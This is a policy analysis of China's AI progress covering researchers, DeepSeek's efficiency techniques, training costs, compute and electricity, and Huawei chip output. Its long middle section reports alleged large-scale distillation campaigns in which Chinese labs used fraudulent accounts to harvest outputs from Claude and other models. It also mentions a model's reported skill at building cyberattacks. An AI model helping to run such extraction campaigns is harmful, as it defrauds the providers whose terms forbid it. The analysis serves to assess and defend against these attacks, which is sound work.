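The best figures on AI researchers come from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference that accepts about a quarter of the papers it receives. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, traces the education and employers of more than 10,000 authors from the 2025 conference, about 40% of the total. It treats the country where a researcher earned their first degree as their country of origin.

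| Share of sampled NeurIPS authors | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| Working in China, among those with a first degree from China | 57% | 69% |

China educates more of these researchers than before and keeps a larger share of them, and the two changes matter about equally. If only 57% of the Chinese-trained authors had stayed, as in 2022, those who stayed would have made up 33% of the 2025 sample instead of 40%.

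Most of the people who stay in China are probably new graduates, because few established emigrants have gone back. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones.

China also remains a net exporter of talent. In the 2025 sample, it had educated 1,729 more researchers than it employed. It attracts few people from elsewhere. Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* reports that 97% of the sampled researchers working in China had trained there, while only 34% of those working in the United States were US-trained. According to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), special visas and research grants have not solved the problem.

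DeepSeek fits this pattern. *DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), by Johnston and Zegart of the Hoover Institution, examines the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose careers could be established, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Foreign experience still matters a lot among the leading researchers. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers have purely Chinese careers, and the 80 authors with a past American affiliation are the most cited group.

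Conference authorship is an imperfect measure of the ability to build frontier models. American companies keep much of their best work secret, so their staff may be under-represented. China's researchers are also younger. La Nación's *China está ganando la carrera por el talento de la IA*, a translation of an Economist article, puts the share of students among researchers at 47% in China and 30% in the West. Students can invent good methods, but few have run a training job on thousands of chips.

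Chinese companies fill that gap partly with returnees. KrASIA describes firms such as Ant Group and Kuaishou recruiting them from booths at NeurIPS. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, and the researcher Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent. The Greek news site InfoCom (2026) reports that Ma told an interviewer pay in China is now fairly close to Silicon Valley's.

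Beijing may be making China less attractive to Chinese AI researchers overseas. Bloomberg reported in May 2026, citing unnamed sources, that some AI staff at private companies now need official permission to travel abroad. The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission* names Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected. The rule could keep researchers in China, but Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* says it could also deter those overseas from returning and prompt others to leave early.

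### Labs that compete and borrow

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai released at least six leading models between late April and the end of August 2026, or about one every three weeks. Most of these models are open-weight, so customers can easily switch between them. A lab that stops improving its models soon loses users, and perhaps researchers. The field is also large, with 302 generative AI services registered with the Chinese authorities by January 2025, according to Recorded Future's *Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025).

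When chips are short, competition wastes computing power because several labs each train a similar model with a fraction of the national supply. Publication offsets some of that waste, because when one lab describes a method in detail, its rivals can skip the failed experiments that led to it.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical paper on its V4 models, contains good examples of this borrowing. DeepSeek trained most of the network with Muon, a procedure for updating a model's parameters. Independent researchers devised Muon, and Moonshot adapted it for large language models. DeepSeek also adopted hyper-connections, ByteDance's technique for widening the path that carries information from layer to layer. In DeepSeek's own trials, the technique often made training unstable when the network had many layers, so its engineers restricted the connections mathematically to keep signals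 from growing without limit as they passed through.

Other developers also build on DeepSeek's work. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher, told a House committee in April that Z.ai had adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how another group trained the V4 models further on Huawei's Ascend chips, which it could do because DeepSeek had published the weights. American labs can read DeepSeek's papers too, and DeepSeek has used two techniques for stabilising models from a 2025 OpenAI publication.

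### How the efficiency methods work

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary network, every parameter takes part in the calculation for every token. A mixture-of-experts model has many small sub-networks, called experts, in each layer, and only a few of them run for any one token. DeepSeek gives the steps in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

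1. A router compares the token's vector u with a vector eᵢ that represents expert i. This gives the expert a score between 0 and 1: sᵢ = sigmoid(u · eᵢ).
2. The router adds a small correction bᵢ to each score and picks the experts with the highest totals.
3. It rescales the original scores of those experts so that they add up to 1.
4. The chosen experts process the token. The layer adds their outputs together, weighted by the rescaled scores, and includes the output of a shared expert that handles every token.

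The correction spreads tokens more evenly across the experts. After each training step, the software lowers bᵢ for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Without this adjustment, a few experts would receive most of the tokens, and the chips that hold the rest would sit idle.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token, about one in 18. V4-Pro runs six of the 384 routed experts in each layer, and uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters, about one in 33. The effect on training follows from a standard approximation:

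training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. Training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token, so the run took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many. The real saving is smaller, because such a model would also be more capable. All of V3's parameters must still fit in the chips' memory.

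Sparse attention helps models handle long texts. Attention is the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, and the computation it requires grows with the square of the text's length. The model must also store data about every earlier token. V3 already reduced this storage by compressing the data and reconstructing the details when needed.

In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek added a lightweight preliminary search called the "lightning indexer". It quickly scores every earlier token for relevance, and the model then applies full attention only to the highest-scoring ones. *IndexCache* (2026) reports that the model keeps 2,048 tokens, so at the end of a million-token text, full attention covers about one earlier token in 500. But the indexer still has to score all of them, and in very long texts this becomes a large part of the computation.

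V4 shortens the list before searching it. In roughly half of the layers, the model merges every four tokens into one entry, which turns a million tokens into 250,000 entries, and V4-Pro selects 1,024 of those. In the other layers, it merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all of the resulting entries, about 7,800. It also keeps the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, because nearby words usually matter most. DeepSeek reports that at a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation for each new token and 10% of its storage.

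These savings also improve the models' abilities. Reasoning models learn by making long attempts at problems and receiving a reward for good ones. If each attempt takes less compute, a lab can run more of them on the same chips.

Low-precision training uses fewer bits for each number. Labs commonly use 16, but DeepSeek did most of V3's heavy multiplication in eight. Eight bits can represent at most 256 different values, so a single very large number can force many small ones to round to zero. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains how DeepSeek limited such errors. DeepSeek divided the numbers into small groups, each with its own scale, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. It regularly moved running totals into 32-bit storage to stop small errors from building up. It also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including the router and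 the attention step, at higher precision.

DeepSeek checked the method by training two smaller models both ways. The relative error stayed below 0.25%, according to the survey *DeepSeek* (2025). For V4, the company used four bits for the experts' weights. This saves memory, but current chips do not run the calculation any faster. Chan cites research that found a loss of quality at extremely low precision, so the efficiency gains from lowering precision have a limit.

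### What the $5.6 million figure covers

DeepSeek calculated its published cost for V3 from H800 chip-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 each. The figure was widely cited as evidence that China could build a frontier model very cheaply.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
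| Post-training (practice on instructions and problems) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figure is plausible. DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would complete the main stage in 54 days. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checks the reported figure against scaling laws, the standard formulas that relate a model's size and training data to the compute it needs. They predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, which is close to the reported number. DeepSeek made good use of these known relationships but did not train its model with less compute than they predict. Its cluster was small by American standards, with about an eighth as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3 405B, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025).

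But the $5.6 million covers only the final training run and omits salaries. DeepSeek states in the same report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architecture, algorithms and data. V3's post-training also used outputs from R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, which had its own development costs.

Suppose a lab rents 2,048 chips for a year at $2 an hour each, which costs about $36 million, and the final training run occupies them for only 57 days. If the lab also employs 200 people at $200,000 each, that adds $40 million. The year's programme then costs $76 million, nearly 14 times DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million, before any spending on data or on serving customers. An analyst who compared DeepSeek's figure with an American company's annual research budget would therefore be comparing the cost of one training run with the cost of a year's research.

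### Capital, electricity and customers

Chinese companies have much less money for compute than American ones. Chan told the committee that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of $160 billion each and about nine times Alibaba's yearly rate. These budgets are mostly for data centres around the world, so they are a poor measure of research spending, but the gap is too large for accounting differences to explain.

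Start-ups have tighter funding limits. DeepSeek began with backing from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund, and Z.ai and MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. A listing raises money for compute and lets a lab pay researchers in shares. It also requires the lab to publish accounts, which helps outside analysts. State investment funds also supply some capital, but Recorded Future judged in May 2025 that total private investment in American AI companies far exceeded that in Chinese ones.

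China's clearest physical advantage is electricity, of which it generates more than twice as much as the United States. This has probably had little effect on its models so far. If each H800 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, V3's whole training run used around 4 million kilowatt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost $0.4 million, less than a tenth of the chip rent. The cluster would have drawn about three megawatts, which many industrial sites can supply.

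Power becomes a serious constraint at the gigawatt scale that American data centres are now reaching. A gigawatt could run more than 600,000 H800s. Chan notes that Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting many of them, which uses power less efficiently. Ample electricity makes this approach practical, so electricity should matter more if China can make many more chips of its own.

Customers affect progress less directly. Chinese policy favours the use of AI in factories, hospitals and offices, and companies there want models that are cheap to run. This demand rewards efficiency methods that also save compute in training. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen for customer service.

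However, a popular model earns little when users can download it for free, and American companies earn far more from their models. People who run the downloaded weights themselves also send no usage data back to the developer. Serving the customers who do pay takes chips away from training. Industrial demand therefore better explains why Chinese labs make good, cheap models than how they follow the frontier so closely.

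### Did the chip shortage cause the efficiency gains?

Chan argues that Chinese labs have made efficiency central to their research "largely out of necessity". DeepSeek's software supports him, because it includes work that a lab with all the best hardware it wanted would have had less reason to do. In a mixture-of-experts model, chips constantly send tokens to one another and can sit idle when the connections between them are slow. For V4, DeepSeek split the experts into small waves so that some calculate while others exchange data. In ordinary use, the model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times faster than with strong conventional software, and the need for fast connections fell. DeepSeek tested the approach on both Nvidia and Huawei chips.

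Yet a lab with many chips also gains from using them well. Google researchers did much of the earlier work on mixture-of-experts models when they had no shortage of hardware, and American companies are also moving to four-bit numbers. Chinese labs may look more efficient partly because they describe their methods in public, while the leading American labs publish little about their architecture.

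Efficiency also multiplies compute and does not replace it:

effective compute = physical compute × efficiency

Suppose a Chinese lab has 10 units of compute and an American lab has 100. The Chinese lab doubles its efficiency and publishes the method, and the American lab adopts it. They now have 20 and 200 effective units. The ratio is unchanged, but the absolute difference has doubled. A more efficient method narrows the gap only while the other side does not have it or cannot use it.

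DeepSeek's choices fit this account. By the approximation above, V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, three times as many as V3. The company combined its efficiency gains with a larger training run instead of using them to train an equally good model with less compute. Even so, it estimated that V4-Pro's reasoning trailed the best American models by three to six months, and CAISI's tests suggested eight. Chip scarcity can also slow the search for efficient methods, because researchers need chips to test ideas.

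The shortage probably did push Chinese labs towards efficiency. There is no good evidence that it left them with better models than they would have built with more chips, and Chan himself thinks export controls have slowed China's AI development in the near term. A stronger test would compare Chinese labs that have plenty of compute with equally talented ones that do not. If necessity were the main cause, the labs with less compute should produce more of the important methods.

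### What outsiders can watch

Analysts can follow most of these drivers in public sources, but the evidence arrives at different times.

| Driver | Open evidence | Timing | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Conference authors, career histories, job moves | Often a year late | Staff who don't publish |
| Methods | Papers, code, downloadable weights | Sometimes months before a major model | Methods a lab keeps secret |
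| Capital | Company accounts, share sales, spending plans | Months or years ahead | Private companies; plans that fall through |
| Electricity | Power contracts, satellite images of data centres | Months ahead | Which chips are inside, and what they run |
| Customers | Prices, downloads, company announcements | After release | Use inside companies and government |

Technical papers have given useful warning of new models before. DeepSeek published its sparse attention by December 2025 and released V4, which builds on it, the following April. Small models can also show what is coming. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash, which uses 13 billion parameters per token, beats the larger V3.2 on most base-model tests. If outside testers found a result like that before the lab had trained a bigger version, they could expect a jump in performance from the bigger one.

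The most worrying sign would be a productive team that stopped publishing while its company acquired far more computing power. The two changes together would justify a closer look, though neither means much alone, since researchers move jobs and cloud companies build data centres for ordinary customers. The agencies would then need the lab's internal test results and its plans for the next training run, which open sources rarely contain.

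## How much do Chinese labs owe to copying American models?

Strong evidence shows that several Chinese labs have trained models on the outputs of American ones, but the evidence on how much this helped them is much weaker. US agencies call copying the core of these labs' development strategy, while people familiar with the labs call it one factor among several.

### What distillation can transfer

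In distillation, the model that supplies the outputs is the teacher and the model that learns from them is the student. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces the term to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean. In their version, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. Training lowers this quantity:

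loss = −Σ p(w) × log q(w)

Here p(w) is the teacher's probability for token w, q(w) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. A customer who queries a commercial model usually receives only text. The student then learns from the one token the teacher produced at each point, and the loss becomes −log q(w) for that token. If the teacher gave "Paris" 80% and "Lyon" 15% and produced "Paris", the student receives only "Paris", without the probabilities. The student learns less from each example, but the developer does not need access to the teacher's parameters.

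Much distillation is ordinary commercial practice. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) notes that labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. American developers learn from Chinese models too. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a press report that the American lab Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. The dispute is about permission, since OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' outputs to train competitors, and Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

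Distillation works best for skills that a written answer shows in full, such as the steps of a calculation. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, considers frontier models' outputs an efficient way to start training a student model to reason. Long tasks transfer less well because errors accumulate. If neither model can recover from a mistake, a teacher that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of 100-step tasks, while a student that gets each step right 98% of the time completes only 13%. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, accepted in an April 2026 memorandum that copied models do not reach the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

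A teacher model can also help train a student model without supplying answers to imitate. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers, and that labs collect tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for successful attempts. A student that learns from its own attempts at checkable tasks may eventually outperform its teacher.

### What American companies and agencies allege

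In 2024, Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large volumes of data from OpenAI's service, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI sent the House select committee on China a memo the same month, according to Mahmood, a witness at the committee's April hearing. Google reported that attackers had prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times in an apparent attempt to clone it, according to *US agencies accuse six Chinese AI firms* (Blackwood, 2026).

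In June, Anthropic attributed a larger campaign to operators affiliated with Alibaba. The campaign involved 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to the Special Competitive Studies Project's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* reports that Anthropic has since said it disrupted further attacks from seven China-based labs.

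The US government made its own accusation on 8 September in a joint advisory from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named six firms and wrote that they had extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge.

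| Firm | Claude exchanges in Anthropic's February and June disclosures | What the firm improved, according to the joint advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | more than 28.8 million | Qwen models |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | M2 |
| Moonshot AI | more than 3.4 million | Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 |
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | V3 and R1 |
| StepFun | no figure | Step 4 |
| Z.ai | no figure | step-by-step reasoning |

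Anthropic had high confidence in its February attributions. It matched account records to the labs' infrastructure and staff, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. Outsiders cannot check those records, and SCSP treats the counts as company allegations that nobody has independently verified. Some of the exchanges had little to do with making models more capable. DeepSeek used Claude to write politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, and the agencies report that MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool for everyday software work.

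The advisory is too imprecise to show how much any one Chinese model depended on American models. It lists 12 American models whose outputs DeepSeek allegedly used for V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after V3 and R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. The advisory's list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can download. Neither oddity disproves the main allegation, but an Estimate would have to resolve both.

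In their report of 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee go further, concluding in their third finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committees drew on the September advisory, so their finding is not fully independent of it. They also received classified briefings and attached a classified annex, which may contain better evidence.

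The same finding includes criticism of American firms for supplying training data to Chinese labs, a trade separate from distillation. Vendors hire professionals to write difficult problems, solutions and marking standards, then sell them to developers. Six large Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year on such data, according to a Forbes figure used by an advocacy group and repeated in Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). If the figure is right, Chinese models gain American expertise through purchased data as well as through copying.

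### How China has answered

The Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique used worldwide, including by American companies. The ministry also said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The Foreign Ministry credited China's progress to scientific self-reliance.

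DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's February allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At a July meeting in Chengdu, they defended distillation but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times. They made no firm commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their regulator how to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organised collection.

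Some of the best evidence of copying comes from Chinese documents rather than American accusations. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into industry. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and building 10,750 bilingual examples from them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's own researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers do not concern the companies' most advanced models.

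### How much weaker would the models be without it?

The quantity to estimate is the difference between the model a lab has and the one it would have built with other data:

contribution = actual ability − ability with the next-best data

A lab that lost access to Claude might still get quite good data by buying more expert-written examples or learning from an open-weight Chinese model. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that strong open-weight teacher models remove the need for access to Claude or GPT. But part of the American contribution could survive in those models if their developers had distilled American models earlier.

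Suppose that losing access to American models' outputs would lower a lab's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by 3 points. A lab 7 points behind the frontier would then be 10 points behind. If the frontier advances 14 points a year, the lab's lag would grow from 6 months to about 8½. An official would want to know whether the true loss is 1 point, 3 or 10.

#### What the volume of copying can show

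The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the labs' work. The inference is weak because copying costs so little that it is worth doing even for a small gain. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, the 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would cost less than $0.9 million, and DeepSeek's 150,000 would cost $4,500. The agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it omits the true cost of distilled data. On these assumptions, that cost is trivial unless it includes what American companies spent to build the copied models.

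At 2,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's exchanges would contain 300 million tokens. The main training of V3 used 14.8 trillion, about 50,000 times as many. So little copied text cannot have supplied most of the model's general knowledge. It also could not have shown DeepSeek how to build its sparse attention or keep thousands of chips busy, because a model's answers do not reveal its developer's engineering.

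But a small amount of data can matter a lot in post-training, which took only 5,000 of V3's 2.8 million chip-hours. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a dataset 14 times the size of the one the Shanghai researchers built.

The volume of copying also doesn't predict model quality across firms. MiniMax had about 87 times as many recorded exchanges as DeepSeek, yet both had models in the top 15 of the Artificial Analysis ranking in February. The comparison is rough because the counts are minimums and cover only Claude.

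#### Abilities that American companies do not sell

Chinese labs can't easily copy abilities they have no access to, so strength in those areas would suggest independent skill. One American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model matches Mythos Preview at building cyberattacks. If so, Z.ai probably developed part of this ability itself, because it had no ordinary access to Mythos Preview. General coding skill learned from public American models would also help.

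Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, came close to both models on science questions but fell far behind them on rewriting programs. If Z.ai used the distilled data to train GLM-5.2, the data transferred the ability to give short answers much better than the ability to complete long tasks. If Z.ai saved the data for GLM-5.3, GLM-5.2's scores are not evidence about distillation from those two models.

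#### The timing of progress

If copying drove progress, Chinese models should improve soon after American releases and rarely reach a new ability first, because a lab normally has to wait for a model's release before copying it. The usual lag of six or seven months fits that pattern, but it would also fit labs that work independently with fewer chips.

While MiniMax's campaign to copy Claude was still under way, Anthropic saw the company redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. MiniMax evidently valued access to the newest model, but this doesn't show how much its own model improved.

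The longer record gives less support to the agencies' view. SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch's chart show the American lead falling from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025. Most of that period came before the campaigns described in the advisory, which date from late 2024. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the alleged copying continued. Still, earlier, undocumented distillation may have helped narrow the gap, and the January low coincided with the release of DeepSeek's R1, one of the models the agencies say benefited from distillation. SCSP concludes that benchmarks alone cannot separate Chinese engineering gains from the effects of distillation.

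#### What a loss of access would reveal

The clearest real-world evidence would come from a lasting loss of access to American models, but the documented campaigns include no clear cut-off. Anthropic exposed three labs in February, but the activity it attributed to Alibaba began two months later. The agencies also advised American companies to alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, which would make it hard to tell when any cut-off began.

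Chip policy complicates the comparison further, because Washington announced tighter limits on chip sales to China on 16 November 2026. A wider gap in 2027 could result from losing chips, losing access to American models, or both. Differences among labs might help to separate the causes. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a permanent cut-off from American models would be a temporary setback, and that independent labs would suffer more than large technology companies with their own data. If Moonshot and MiniMax fell back while ByteDance, with similar access to chips, did not, the loss of distillation would be the likelier cause.

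Researchers could already measure part of the benefit by post-training two copies of a downloadable Chinese base model with the same compute, one with outputs from American models and one without. The difference in scores on unseen tasks would show how much those outputs help at that stage of training. The test would miss the effect of any American outputs already in the base model's data.

#### Weighing the competing claims

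Published judgements vary widely, and most come from people with an interest in the answer. Anthropic, which competes with these labs and supports export controls, says their advances depend "in significant part" on American capabilities. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, also crediting engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan testified that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent and does not fully explain Chinese progress. Beren thinks a cut-off would not massively hamper Chinese labs.

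The evidence better supports calling distillation a useful shortcut than calling it "core", the agencies' word. Distillation probably sped up work on reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, where the campaigns concentrated. It cannot explain the labs' architectures or their ability to run large training jobs. It is uncertain whether losing it would delay the labs by one month or six, and an Estimate should give any such figure with low confidence.

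### Theft of trade secrets

Stolen documents can reveal what a model's answers do not, including how a company connects its chips and runs its training. In the best-documented case, Linwei Ding, a software engineer Google hired in 2019, copied confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023. Prosecutors said at trial that he copied more than 500 files, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, while NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that a 2025 indictment alleged more than 1,000.

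The files described Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. This knowledge would be valuable in China, where companies compensate for weaker chips by connecting many of them. While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior post at a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded another, Zhisuan. A Zhisuan document proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

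In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. He ruled that the evidence could not prove beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison.

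Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with the theft (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

Analysts can call something likely on much less evidence than a criminal court requires, so the ruling on espionage does not settle the intelligence question. But to show that the theft contributed to frontier AI, the agencies would have to find Google's designs or software in use at a Chinese lab. A conviction for theft does not establish that anyone trained a model with the stolen designs, and neither Rongshu nor Zhisuan makes any of China's leading models. One prosecution is also weak evidence of how often such thefts succeed, since the most successful ones may never reach a court.

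## How many advanced AI chips can China make?

Huawei, China's largest AI chip company, will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, according to Epoch AI's median estimate. Together, these chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the computing power Nvidia will ship that year. Other Chinese designers add to the national total. Many of Huawei's chips still contain foreign parts that it stockpiled or smuggled. Fast memory is the scarcest Chinese-made component and limits output more than the supply of processors.

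### From design to finished chip

Design is the easiest step for Chinese companies because it needs engineers and software rather than expensive factories. IDC, a market research firm, counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, 28% of the market (Baptista and Pan, 2026, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. *China's drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, by the Berlin think tank MERICS, found that Chinese designers still depended on Western design software and competed for the same factory capacity.

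A chip factory prints many copies of a design, called dies, on a silicon wafer. China's most advanced processor factories belong to Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC). TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, prints its finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells and which China cannot buy. SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which need several exposures to print one fine pattern. Each extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error.

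Epoch AI estimates that SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre. The TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin, its successor to Blackwell, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this roughly twofold advantage until 2030.

Some dies on every wafer have defects, and the share that work is the yield. If defects fall at random, yield drops quickly as dies get larger:

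yield = e^(−defects per cm² × die area in cm²)

If 70% of 137 mm² phone-chip dies work, there are 0.26 defects per cm². At that rate, 35% of 400 mm² dies would work, but only 18% of 665 mm² dies. Huawei's 2025 chip, the Ascend 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm², and its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm². Huawei probably chose smaller dies because it expected to rely more on SMIC.

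Actual yields are poorly known. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, cites estimates of 5 to 20% for Ascend chips, compared with a likely 60 to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell.

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. Without it, the processor sits idle because data arrives too slowly. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate production, and the US government restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024. The main Chinese producer, CXMT, made very little HBM in 2025 and is now expanding, and a smaller company, XMC, is starting production.

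The last step is packaging, in which a factory joins the dies and memory stacks on a densely wired base. China has large, experienced packaging companies, but they have mostly worked on simpler products. A failed package wastes working dies and scarce memory.

### A worked example

The output of HBM-equipped chips depends on whichever component runs out first:

finished chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

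SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated SMIC's advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. It thought Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000 of those wafers. For memory, IFP cites a SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT would make 2.2 million stacks in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's output and that 80% of packages work. The calculation for a version of the Ascend 950 with two dies and four memory stacks then runs as follows:

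1. SMIC processes 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. Each holds about 140 dies of 400 mm², which makes 33.6 million dies.
2. At a yield of 35%, 11.8 million dies work, enough for 5.9 million chips.
3. Huawei receives 1.65 million memory stacks, enough for about 410,000 chips.
4. Memory runs out first. With 80% of packages working, Huawei finishes about 330,000 chips.

Even if only 5% of the dies worked, SMIC would supply enough for 840,000 chips, twice as many as the memory allows. Because memory is the limit, doubling its supply would double the number of HBM-equipped chips, and extra wafers would add none. Epoch AI's own estimate for chips with Chinese HBM in 2026 is lower, at 240,000, partly because it allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip.

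Huawei reaches 1.5 million by using other kinds of memory as well. Epoch AI divides the total like this:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory without HBM stacks, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

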